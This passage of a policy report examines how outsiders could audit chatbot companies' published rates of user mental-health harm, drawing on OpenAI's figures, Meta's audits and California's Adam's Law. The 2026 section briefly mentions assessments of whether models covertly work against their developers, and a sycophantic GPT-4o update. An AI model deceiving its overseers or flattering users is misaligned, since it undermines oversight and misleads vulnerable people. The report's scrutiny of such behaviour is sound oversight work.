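A chatbot company could make a similar mistake without intending to deceive. In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 flagged users, or 2%, need emergency treatment within a month. Suppose the software that prepares the research data leaves out inactive accounts. This removes 3,000 people, including 150 of the 200 who needed treatment, because many of those 200 stopped using the chatbot after the crisis. Researchers would then find 50 emergencies among 7,000 users, a rate of 0.7%, even if every record in their file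 were accurate.

Giglietto found the error because he could compare the dataset with another figure Facebook had published. For a chatbot, researchers could compare the number of accounts in the dataset with user totals the company reports elsewhere. If they had both test accounts and access to logs, they could also hold test conversations and later check whether these appeared in the data.

### Claims that need the logs

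OpenAI's published claims differ in how far outsiders can test them.

| Claim | What outsiders can do without logs | What they would need to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week | Check the arithmetic and question the definition | A random sample of users, including people the classifier did not flag |
| Poor replies in real use fell by 65% | Compare the old and new models on invented conversations, if both are still available | Real replies from before and after the update, graded in the same way |
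| Staff usually alert a parent within an hour | Stage a crisis and time the alert | The time of each flag, review and alert |
| Fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for over three hours without a break | Survey teenagers or ask them to donate usage records | Usage records that include teenagers on adult accounts |

One transcript can disprove a claim that a chatbot never encourages self-harm, and a dozen staged crises can show that an alert system is unreliable. But test accounts, however many there are, can't show how often real users are in danger or what share of those users the company detects. Donated logs can't either, unless the donors are representative of all users.

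A company's claim that it misses few people in danger is the hardest to verify, because researchers would have to search the conversations of many people who were never at risk.

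## The case for outside checks on metrics that developers design

A company's figures may be accurate even if nobody outside can check them. The case for an outside check rests on three premises: the company makes the choices that produce the figures, it gains from good results, and readers can't repeat the measurement. If all three hold, readers would see much the same announcement whether the company measured carefully or picked the most flattering of several honest results.

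Readers can't repeat the measurement, because only the company can draw a random sample of its users' conversations. The premises about choice and gain need more support.

### How honest choices change a figure

Suppose a chatbot's 10 million weekly users send it a billion messages a week. In one week, its classifier flags 75,000 messages from 15,000 users as describing a suicide plan. The company could publish either figure in each row of this table without making a false statement.

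| Choice | One honest figure | Another honest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 0.15% of users described a suicide plan | 0.6% of users expressed suicidal thoughts, with or without a plan |
| Threshold | 0.15% of users had a classifier score above 0.5 | 0.09% of users had a score above 0.9 |
| Denominator | 0.15% of users | 0.0075% of messages |
| Period | 0.15% of users in a week | 0.04% of users on an average day |
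| Baseline | 70% fewer poor replies than in April | 25% fewer poor replies than in January |

The daily rate is based on the assumptions that five million people use the chatbot each day and that each flagged person mentions the plan on only one day. The last row uses assumed rates of poor replies to these users: 4% in January, 10% in April after a bad update, and 3% now.

The company also chooses when to publish. Suppose the true rate stays the same all year, but each monthly estimate has a typical chance error of 5%. On average, the lowest of the twelve estimates would be about 8% below the true rate. A company that published only that estimate could report an improvement even though the rate had not changed.

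OpenAI had to make all of these choices in October 2025, and it explained some of them. In a footnote, it wrote that it had measured the 65% to 80% fall in poor replies against the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, a natural baseline because the new model replaced it. According to Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*, OpenAI had made GPT-5 more sycophantic after its launch because users missed the warmth of GPT-4o. If the 15 August version included that change, part of the improvement may have come from undoing it.

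Improving a classifier can make a company look worse because the classifier detects more signs of harm. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that it sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated how serious it was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. If a company made the same adjustment to the classifier it uses to count signs of harm, its published rate would rise even though its users had not changed, and a competitor that left its classifier alone would appear safer.

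### What a company gains from a good result

According to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, the shares of users who returned daily and weekly became key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Those measures also count people who return because of an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance is meant to separate healthy engagement from attachment that harms a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Where the company draws that line affects both its published rate of harm and how much profitable use it has to discourage. Platformer points out that OpenAI is trying to reduce dependence among some distressed users while building products that people feel they can't live without.

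According to an extract from the same investigation on the MIT Media Lab's website, safety researchers suggested after OpenAI's joint study of heavy users that people in very long sessions be prompted to take a break. Some people at the company thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the idea lapsed until reports of severe effects on some users emerged months later. The delay may have reflected commercial reluctance or ordinary scientific caution, and outsiders can't tell which.

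Lawsuits also give companies a reason to publish figures selectively, or not at all. Plaintiffs could use a high published rate as evidence that the company knew about a danger. Companies have less reason to lie, because a false figure could also be damaging if it came out in court. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a California court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding.

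OpenAI's disclosure is evidence against a simple version of the argument from incentives, because a company that cared only about appearances would not have published rates implying that more than a million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning. But OpenAI did put the good news first. Santa Clara University notes that the announcement's subtitle featured the 65% to 80% improvement.

Independent tests also suggest that the models improved. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI found that the new model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises. Digital Trends reports that researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. These tests support OpenAI's claim that its models improved, but they don't confirm the size of the improvement it reported. The three premises therefore give readers a reason to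 want the figures checked, but not a reason to think they are false.

### What Adler and Georgetown asked for

Two weeks before OpenAI published its rates, Altman said that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, responded in *The New York Times* the day after the rates appeared. In the passages Tangermann quotes, Adler wrote that people deserved more than the company's word and told OpenAI to "Prove it". He called the rates a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI had not compared them with rates from earlier months.

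Adler recommended regular reports, perhaps every quarter, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety matters. *Moral hazard*, DT Next's condensed reprint of his essay, also includes his view that transparency may not be enough without laws. A fixed schedule would prevent a company from publishing only its best month. It would do less to prevent changes in definitions and thresholds, so a company could still report a lower rate every quarter by making its classifier slightly stricter each time.

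In the Georgetown Law critique, three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies complained that OpenAI had not explained what standards guided its definitions or described in detail how it found problematic conversations. They also objected to OpenAI's warning that future figures might not be comparable with past ones. The warning was honest, and a company should improve its methods when it can, but readers can't account for the changes unless the company publishes its methods in detail.

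The former officials also asked whether the clinicians who advised OpenAI were independent, and whether they could influence the company when their advice conflicted with making money. They suspected that the clinicians had only evaluated finished models. OpenAI's announcement suggests a larger role, since some of the clinicians wrote ideal replies and advised on the company's approach.

However, the tasks OpenAI listed for the clinicians did not include checking its estimates of how many users were at risk. OpenAI also did not say whether the clinicians could publish their disagreements with the company.

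### Publishing, standardising and auditing

Suppose one company reports that 0.15% of its users show suicidal intent, while another reports 0.05% but counts only people who mention both a method and a date. If both companies published their counting rules, readers would learn that the rates aren't comparable, but they still wouldn't know which chatbot had more users in danger.

Readers could compare the two companies' rates if both used the same definition and applied it correctly. An audit could check how they applied it, and might find, for example, that the second company's software had left out everyone who closed their account that week. But an auditor who checked only whether the company had followed its own definition could approve the 0.05% even if the definition was too narrow.

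OpenAI has published parts of its methods. When it updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, OpenAI explained that it ran its safety tests, including those on mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the model that way. It tested the model's capabilities at the highest setting. Readers can judge whether that choice was sensible, but they must trust that OpenAI ran the tests as described.

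Standardisation has begun with tests of chatbots' replies. OpenAI's MentalHealthBench is one example, although a company that writes a public test also influences how its own models rank. *Development, Validation and AI Chatbot Evaluation* (2026) presents another, AMHART, which checks whether replies to adolescents with anxiety or depression contain what clinical guidelines recommend. In simulated conversations with Claude 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and two versions of ChatGPT, the replies covered more of the relevant criteria for moderate symptoms than for severe ones. Neither test standardises the rates of harm that companies calculate from real conversations.

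### What companies have offered in 2026

OpenAI now says that outside assessment is valuable. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations whose staff will work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the project, these staff may see unreleased models, source code, evaluation data and monitoring systems.

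The assessors will examine whether models might covertly work against their developers, how models change during training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch bad behaviour. None of the announced projects covers how often users show signs of suicidal intent, psychosis or dependence. Earlier outside testing had a similar focus. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged assessments of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking.

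Of the new projects, a six-week review by Transluce is the closest to an audit of user-harm metrics. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will assess the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI has therefore accepted that outsiders can usefully inspect measures it designed. It could let them inspect its mental health measures too, although those involve more private data.

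Critics say OpenAI's new programme gives assessors less access than Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the organisations credible but agrees that the arrangement falls short of the promise.

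The assessors may publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information. For an audit of harm rates on similar terms, the company would need to agree in advance not to treat its classifier's error rates as confidential.

Anthropic has also promised to host outside evaluators, and it has analyzed Claude conversations for independent researchers. Neither company appears to have promised an outside audit of its published rates of harm to users.

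### Objections to auditing

Developers know their products better than outsiders do, and outsiders can make mistakes when testing them. OpenAI says this may have happened when Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's parental alerts. It told Marketplace (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026) that if most of the tests ended before the parental controls were fully active, they could not establish whether the alerts worked as designed. But Daily Sabah's *ChatGPT for Teens deemed ‘unacceptable risk’ to children* (2026) reports that the institute had confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the features were fully launched.

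Disputes like this are a good reason to give auditors access to documents and staff, but not to let developers check themselves, because a company can know its product well and still not look for the right problem. According to Adler, OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy with less than $10 of computing power before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Definitions are also still changing, and making one compulsory could lock in a poor choice. Axios' *Chatbots still pose mental health risks* (2026) describes tests by Mpathic in which leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when risk was subtle or developed slowly. A standard based only on explicit prompts would have made the problem look nearly solved. This is a strong argument against standardising too early, but a weaker one against auditing, because an auditor can check a figure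 against the definition the company was using at the time.

Disclosure can also hurt the most candid company. Journalists multiplied OpenAI's percentages by its user count and reported more than a million people in danger, but they could not do the same for a company that had published no rate. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* describes a similar imbalance in mental health care. Companies that seek approval from the US Food and Drug Administration spend time and money meeting its safety requirements, while companies that sell chatbots directly to consumers can avoid them.

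A voluntary audit would add to the candid company's costs. A rule that required audits only of published figures might be worse, because a company could avoid it by publishing nothing. The objection therefore supports requiring all large chatbot companies to measure harm and have the results audited much more than it supports auditing none of them.

Publishing exact thresholds could help people evade them, for example by showing someone planning an attack which statements lead to a police referral. Users have much less reason to evade a system that only counts signs of harm, however, and a company could publish its definitions and error rates while showing the exact settings only to the auditor. Keeping the settings secret would not stop the developer from gaming the metric, since the developer already knows how it works. An auditor could look for gaming by testing the system on conversations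 the developer had never seen.

Audits cost money too, which matters most for small companies. Lawmakers could exempt chatbots with few users or require only the cheaper checks, such as relabelling a few hundred flagged conversations.

False comfort is a more serious problem. People who hear that four independent organisations are working inside OpenAI may assume that someone has checked its suicide figures. Auditors can state prominently what they did not examine, but headlines will often leave this out. A narrow audit could do more harm than good if it led journalists and regulators to stop asking about what it did not cover.

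Regular public reports do not make audits unnecessary, because chatbot conversations are private and outsiders cannot compare the reports with them, as they can with the posts they see on a social network. A company could repeat the same counting error in every quarterly report for years without any reader being able to detect it. Reports would cost less than audits, and comparing published figures can expose mistakes, as it did when Facebook gave researchers incomplete data. OpenAI may be moving toward regular reporting. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, notes that the company has released its first report on teenagers' use.

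## What an audit of harm monitoring would test

Suppose a chatbot company announces that 0.2% of its one million users showed signs of suicidal planning last week. Auditors could check whether the company counted correctly under its own rules, whether those rules pick out the people in danger, or what the chatbot and the staff did after the system flagged someone. A company can pass any one of these checks and fail the other two, so readers can't learn much from the word "audited" unless they know what the auditors examined.

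No chatbot company appears to have gone through such an audit, but each step has a model in statistics, accounting or content moderation.

### Setting the rules and drawing the sample

The auditors begin by writing down what they will measure: the definition, the classifier's threshold, the period, and any accounts the company leaves out. They also record what would count as a failure, such as a recall below 60%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led from the auditing institute AVERI, recommends this practice, known as pre-registration. It stops auditors from adjusting their questions to fit early results, and it stops the company from claiming afterwards that it never meant to count the people its classifier missed. The auditors could pick one week at random from the past three months, so that the company cannot prepare for it.

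Auditors then need to know that the logs cover every user. The company's list of active accounts should match records that other systems keep for other purposes, such as logins and payments. Even a small gap matters if it leaves out people who quit using the chatbot after a crisis.

Running the calculation twice does not solve this problem. Meta (2022), which owns Facebook and Instagram, computes its content-moderation figures once with its main system and again with separate scripts, and investigates any difference above 0.1%. This is a good way to catch arithmetic errors, but if both programs use the same incomplete logs, their results will still match.

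Once the list is complete, the company freezes it and gives the auditors a hash, a short code computed from the file. If anyone alters an entry, the code changes. The auditors generate the random numbers that select users only after receiving the hash, so the company can't remove awkward cases unnoticed.

### Relabelling and test conversations

In this example, the classifier flagged 2,000 users and left 998,000 unflagged. The auditors draw 500 of the flagged users and 20,000 of the unflagged ones, mix them together and hide the classifier's verdicts, because a reviewer who knew that software had flagged someone might be quicker to see danger. Two reviewers label each person separately, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta labels its samples of posts the same way, according to its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022).

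Reviewers' mistakes distort the audit's results most in the unflagged group. If reviewers marked one in 10,000 non-suicidal users as suicidal, the sample would include two false cases, and each would count as about 50 people in the full population. A clinician should therefore recheck every apparent miss.

The auditors would also have held their own conversations with the chatbot throughout the three months, using accounts that the company's reviewers did not know about. Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021) call this kind of work an audit study and distinguish it from financial auditing. They define an audit study as a randomised trial that estimates how often a decision system makes errors.

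Suppose the auditors stage 300 explicit disclosures of a suicide plan, and the classifier flags 240 of them, or 80%. They also stage 300 conversations with only indirect hints, and it flags 90, or 30%. The test shows where the classifier is weak without exposing any real person's chats. It does not give the classifier's overall recall, because nobody knows what share of real cases are explicit. Recall would be 75% if nine in ten were explicit, but 35% if only one in ten were.

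The same staged conversations help test whether the logs are complete. If all 600 appear in the logs, the auditors can be 95% confident that the logs are missing no more than about 0.5% of similar conversations. Some should come from closed accounts, teenagers' accounts and accounts in other languages, where gaps are more likely. One senior employee outside the review team would need a sealed list of the test accounts to prevent a staged crisis from leading to a police visit.

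### Recomputing the rate

| | Flagged users | Unflagged users |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 |
| Rechecked | 500 | 20,000 |
| True cases among those rechecked | 300 | 10 |
| Estimated true cases in the whole group | 1,200 | 499 |

Of the 500 rechecked flags, 300 (60%) were correct, so about 1,200 of the 2,000 flagged users were at risk. Ten of the 20,000 unflagged users checked (0.05%) were also at risk, which implies that the classifier missed about 499 people. The estimated total is 1,699 at-risk users, or about 0.17% of all users, and recall is 1,200 divided by 1,699, or about 71%.

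The company's figure of 0.2% looks nearly right only because the classifier's errors partly cancel out. It wrongly flagged 800 people and missed 499. If the company halved the false flags and changed nothing else, its published rate would fall from 0.20% to 0.16%, although nobody would be safer.

The estimate of 499 missed users is based on only ten people in a random sample. The 95% confidence interval for a count of ten is about 4.8 to 18.4, which puts the number of missed users between about 240 and 920, the true rate between about 0.14% and 0.21%, and recall between about 57% and 83%. Sampling error in the 500 rechecked flags adds much less uncertainty, at most about 90 users in either direction.

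The auditors therefore could not call the 0.2% figure wrong, because it lies inside the range. They could say with some confidence that the classifier misses at least one in six of the people it is meant to find. To halve the uncertainty about missed users, they would have to examine about 80,000 unflagged people, or fewer if they sampled most heavily from those with high risk scores.

### Reading fewer private chats

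As described, the audit requires auditors to read a week of conversations from 20,500 people, nearly all of whom were never at risk. Auditors can limit this intrusion on privacy by working inside the company. Brundage and colleagues point to the "clean rooms" used in merger negotiations, where a few approved people examine confidential data in an isolated environment. For chats, software could remove names before the auditors read them, and the auditors would take away only counts and labels.

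A language model could also do most of the reading. The auditors would bring a grading model from another developer, run it on the company's computers, and set it to select any user whose chats look even slightly worrying. If it selected 400 of the 20,000 unflagged users, people would then read the chats of those 400 and the 500 flagged users, 900 in all.

But the grader might overlook the same people as the company's classifier. The reviewers could check by reading the chats of 1,000 users the grader didn't flag. Even if they found nobody at risk, the true share among such users could still be as high as 0.3%. Across the whole population, that would be more than 2,900 people, well above the total the audit found.

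Greater privacy therefore makes the estimate of missed cases less certain. A reasonable compromise would be to rely on the grader in most audits, test it on staged conversations, and do the full reading only when the company introduces a new classifier.

A newer technology, the secure enclave, may eventually ease the problem. It is a protected part of a computer where the company and the auditors could run a test together without the company seeing the auditors' grader or the auditors seeing the chats. According to Brundage and colleagues, the nonprofit OpenMined has tried this approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

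### Varying the definition and tracing the response

While relabelling, reviewers can note several facts about each person, such as whether they named a method, gave a date or mentioned an earlier attempt. The auditors can then recalculate the rate under stricter and looser definitions without rereading the conversations. This is most useful when a company claims its rate has fallen. If the company still has the older conversations, the auditors can label a sample from before and after the fall. A fall under every plausible definition would support the claim. If the rate fell only among people who named a method, users might have learned that explicit words trigger a warning.

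The auditors check the response by following the 300 confirmed cases. They look at what the chatbot replied, whether a person reviewed the flag, how long this took, and whether the company sent any alert its policy required. They also read the replies to the ten people the classifier missed, since a chatbot may answer well even when the monitoring system flags nothing.

If the company discards account details after counting, nobody can trace what staff did for a particular user, but the auditors can still check who received the weekly rate and what they decided. For example, if the rate of emotional reliance doubled in May, meeting notes or a release checklist should show that someone considered the increase, even if they chose to change nothing.

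A company could measure accurately how many of its users have bad experiences and still help almost none of them. In 2021, Arturo Béjar, who had worked on user safety at Facebook and Instagram, emailed Mark Zuckerberg that about half of Instagram's users said they had had a negative experience in the past week. Of every 10,000 such people, about 100 reported the experience to the company and two got the content removed, according to Boursorama's *Procès Meta* (2026). Not every bad experience calls for removing a post.

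At the end of the audit, the auditors publish what they examined, what they concluded and why, and which records the company refused to show them. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors and record its objections, but not control the conclusions. They also want findings to expire when the facts they depend on change. For a chatbot, a new classifier or a major model update would be a good reason for findings to expire, so some might last only a few months.

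### What outsiders tested at Meta

The nearest precedents are two outside bodies' assessments of Meta's regular reports on posts that break its rules. The main figure in those reports, also called prevalence, is the share of views that show such posts.

The first was the Data Transparency Advisory Group, which Facebook set up in 2018. Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale Law School chaired the group, which had seven academic members. Facebook paid the members a fixed fee in advance so that the money could not depend on their findings, according to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019). Their central question was whether the published metrics were accurate and meaningful. They saw confidential documents and could question Facebook's engineers, but they had no user data and did not audit the data behind the metrics, according to Facebook's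 *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019).

The group found the metrics reasonable and likened prevalence to official crime statistics. Plumb (2019) writes in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* that the group also considered Facebook's system for checking its reviewers' accuracy well designed "if executed as described". The group could not check whether Facebook had followed that description because it had no access to the underlying data.

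Some of the group's 15 recommendations would also suit a chatbot company. The group asked Facebook to publish accuracy rates, give more weight to serious violations, and explore how prevalence relates to real-world harm. Facebook replied that it could not meaningfully establish this relationship in these reports. It also declined to judge its reviewers against users' understanding of the rules, partly because its research suggested that many users did not know them.

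The second assessment, by the accounting firm EY, took 21 months from Facebook's commitment in August 2020 to publication in May 2022, including six months of testing, according to the timeline in Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023). It covered only the last quarter of 2021. EY inspected records, recalculated figures and questioned staff, and Meta gave it access to dozens of employees, according to Sarang's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*. EY judged Meta's controls against the framework Meta uses for its financial reporting.

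EY concluded that Meta's metrics were "fairly stated, in all material respects" under Meta's own criteria, and that Meta's controls were suitably designed. EY stated that it gave no opinion on Meta's policies or on how Meta identified and labelled violating posts. It also warned that other acceptable measurement techniques can produce materially different figures.

EY therefore tested the calculation, and only the part that comes after labelling. The Yale-led group considered the choice of metrics, but on the basis of documents and conversations with staff. Neither reported relabelling a sample of posts, and neither measured whether Meta's response reduced harm. In the example of the million users, an assessment like EY's would confirm that 2,000 flags make 0.2%, without finding the 800 people wrongly flagged or the 499 missed. (Meta's prevalence figures come from people's labels on sampled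 views, so a weak classifier would distort them less, but wrong labels would still go unnoticed.)

The choice of metric can matter more than any error in the calculation. In the figures for the quarter EY examined, self-harm content that broke the rules made up at most 0.05% of views on Instagram. In an internal survey earlier that year, 6.7% of users said they had been exposed to self-harm content in the previous seven days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, obtained a copy of the survey and lists its results in *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*.

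Both figures can be right. If each item viewed has an independent 0.05% chance of breaking the rules, a person who views only 140 items a week has about a 7% chance of seeing at least one that does. Survey respondents may also count posts that upset them but don't break any rules.

Béjar, who ran the survey, testified in August 2026 in a lawsuit that 29 US states had brought against Meta. UNN's *Whistleblower claimed that teenagers encountered harmful content hundreds of times more often* (2026) reports that he said internal surveys had found teenagers encountering graphic or violent content at 100 to 400 times the published rate, and that he called prevalence "a very narrow measure of a very specific thing". Meta denies the states' allegations, and its lawyer argued that the company did not deceive the public about risks to teenagers (NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in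 landmark trial against Meta* (2026)). The published rate could be accurate despite this gap, but a parent may learn little from a certified figure of this kind.

An audit of a chatbot should include at least one measure that the company did not choose, such as a survey asking users whether a conversation left them worse off. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that auditors should be free to define their own metrics instead of only validating the company's.

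Independent researchers have come closer to testing Facebook's labels. According to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*, when Facebook had to classify undeclared ads, it often missed political ones and wrongly labelled others as political. The researchers could look for both kinds of error because ads, unlike chats, are meant for an audience. The political ads that Facebook missed were also absent from its public archive. An archive of flagged chatbot conversations would likewise leave out everyone the classifier had overlooked.

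Meta began publishing one accuracy measure in 2025, six years after the Yale-led group recommended publishing accuracy rates. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures don't measure how many harmful posts Meta misses.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

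| Level | Typical duration | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Finds glaring faults in one system, but relies heavily on what the company says |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Rests mainly on direct evidence; can find negligence and cherry-picked results, but assumes no active deception |
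| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and relevant decisions; continuous monitoring | Finds most concealment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Designed to detect deliberate, well-funded deception |

They think every developer of the most capable AI systems should undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the few leading companies should soon move up to AAL-2. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

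The levels are meant for audits of safety and security in general. The proposal does include emotional dependence, AI-induced psychosis and self-harm among the risks to cover, but it does not assign a level to each test of a harm rate. Judging by the access each test requires, the assignment might look like this:

| Test | Lowest level likely to be enough |
|---|---|
| Record the definition and recompute the rate from the company's totals | AAL-1 |
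| Hold test conversations and judge the chatbot's replies | AAL-1 |
| See whether the classifier flagged the test conversations | AAL-2 |
| Draw a random sample, relabel it and vary the definition | AAL-2 |
| Trace flags and weekly rates to decisions | AAL-2 |
| Confirm that the logs are complete | AAL-2 for accidental gaps, AAL-3 for most deliberate ones |
| Rule out sophisticated falsification of the logs | AAL-4 |

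An auditor at AAL-1 could relabel flagged conversations that the company had selected, but could not know whether the selection was fair. Most of the useful work therefore needs AAL-2. A company that wanted to hide that some users were in danger could still defeat an AAL-2 audit by deleting those users' accounts from every system before the auditors arrived. It would need the help of many employees, any of whom might reveal the deletion. An honest mistake, like the one that removed half of Facebook's American users from a research dataset, seems more likely, and an AAL-2 audit has a good chance of finding such a mistake.

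An audit report on a chatbot should state its level of assurance alongside its scope, because a high level of assurance does not make up for a narrow scope. EY planned its work to obtain "reasonable assurance", a stronger standard in accounting than "limited assurance", so readers had good grounds to trust its conclusion about Meta's arithmetic. But that conclusion did not cover whether the labels were right. A chatbot audit could report "moderate assurance that the company counted correctly under its own definition; no opinion on whether the definition is suitable or whether users received help".

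## What laws and voluntary commitments require

Adam's Law, which California's governor signed on 10 September 2026, will require outside audits of some chatbots from 2029. Auditors must report whether a company has adopted and followed certain policies to protect children, but they don't have to find out how many children come to harm.

### Adam's Law

The law, also known as SB 1119, applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that a chatbot can meet this definition even if its maker did not design it as a companion, so the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. ChatGPT seems likely to qualify because it can remember earlier conversations.

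Most of the duties apply only to companies that let people under 18 use their chatbots. A company that keeps minors out has to check users' ages and explain publicly how it does so, but it needs no audit. The audits also don't have to examine harm to adults.

| Date | What the law requires by then |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments before new releases, a public child safety policy, a crisis protocol, and a way for anyone to report an incident to the company |
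| 1 January 2028 | A channel for consumers to complain to California's Attorney General |
| 1 January 2029 | First audits of chatbots already on the market |
| 1 January 2032 | Audits of companies with revenue below $500 million, which are exempt until then |

After the first audit, a company needs another every two years. It also needs one before substantially changing the chatbot in a way that, according to the company's own risk assessment, would put children at greater risk. One audit can cover several comparable chatbots, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

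The auditor's report must describe the company's policies, its internal controls and any material failure to comply. It must also document how the company tested whether its safety measures work. An auditor could therefore find out why alerts to parents failed to arrive, which Common Sense Media's testers could not determine from outside the company. But the law does not specify what the company's tests must measure, so a company could probably pass without ever having estimated how many suicidal teenagers its classifier misses.

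Auditors are allowed to see "all documentation reasonably necessary" for their work, but the company can make them read it on its premises and can restrict their notes. It is unclear whether "documentation" includes users' conversations. A company could argue that an auditor assessing policies doesn't need a random sample of unflagged chats.

If a company has alerted a parent to an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or knows of a death or serious self-harm linked to a child's conversations, it must keep the relevant chats for at least three years. Audits happen every two years, so these records should last until the next one. They would help an auditor trace how the company responded, but only in cases the company knew about.

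The finished report goes to the company, which writes two summaries. It must send one to the Attorney General within 30 business days, with a senior officer's statement that the summary is accurate. It must post the other, a "high-level summary", on its website within 90 days, and this is the only account of the auditor's findings that parents will see. The Attorney General can demand the full report "for cause" and use it in enforcement, but must otherwise keep it confidential.

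The revenue exemption won't cover Google, Meta or OpenAI, which all earn far more than $500 million a year, but it could cover a smaller company with many young users. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an analysis of an earlier chatbot bill, cites an estimate that the companion app Character.AI has more than 20 million users, who spend an average of about two hours a day on it. Whether such a company needs an audit before 2032 depends on its income, not on how many teenagers use its product or for how long.

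The Attorney General's complaints channel may be as useful as the audits, because it could supply the variety of complaints that researchers need to calculate proportional reporting ratios. However, the law does not require the Attorney General or companies to publish the complaints they receive.

Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. According to a summary in the National Law Review, families can also sue if a child suffers actual harm because a company broke certain safety requirements. Those requirements do not include the audit, so only prosecutors can act against a company that skips it.

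### What earlier drafts required

The framework behind the law began as a ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed in early 2026. They halted it after other child safety groups objected to its contents and to how it was proposed. Legislators took up the framework in two bills. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes one of them as it stood on 25 June, when its audit requirements were considerably stricter.

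| | Draft of 25 June 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of audits | Every year | Every two years, and before some risky changes |
| Rules for auditors | Set by the Attorney General | Set mainly by a separate law, AB 1405 |
| Full audit report | Sent to the Attorney General | Kept by the company unless the Attorney General has cause to ask for it |
| Researchers | Access to audit data, with conditions | No access |
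| Annual public report by the Attorney General | Yes | No |
| Risk assessment | Had to consider the likelihood of harm and data from actual use | Must summarise the results of any tests and describe the methods |

Annual audits had been in the bill since at least the spring, when the Senate Judiciary Committee considered it. According to another analysis by the California Legislature, the Attorney General would have set eligibility rules and ethical standards for auditors. The audits would have started 180 days after those rules took effect. If the Attorney General had met the deadline of 1 January 2028, each company would have had five routine audits by the end of 2032, whereas the enacted law requires two in the same period.

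The draft treated audit reports as confidential too, but an April version let the Attorney General share them with qualified researchers who accepted confidentiality and data protection terms, according to the California Legislature. Researchers might then have compared how different companies tested their classifiers. But they would have depended on what the auditors chose to examine, so the reports were not a substitute for access to the conversations.

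The last row of the table matters most for measuring harm. Requiring risk assessments to include data from actual use would have pushed companies to monitor their chatbots after release and show the results to an auditor. The enacted law lets a company cite public benchmarks and its own tests. If it relies only on public benchmarks, it must explain why it did nothing else. Tests using simulated conversations would probably satisfy the law.

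Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had called the requirements of SB 1119 overly prescriptive and burdensome. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records that the Assembly amended the bill on 17 and 28 August, then passed it on 31 August. Descriptions from early summer therefore refer to a much stronger version of the bill.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section. The first defines an independent auditor as one who comes from outside the company and makes decisions free of its influence. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the audit's result. The lead auditor must also certify the findings under penalty of perjury.

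This version will apply only if another bill, AB 1405, fails to take effect by 1 January 2027. AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026, and California laws normally take effect the following January, so the second version, which has no independence clauses or perjury certificate, should apply. The perjury certificate still appears in the law's official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), but it will probably never be used.

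AB 1405 does not require anyone to have an audit. It creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for audits that check compliance with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must:

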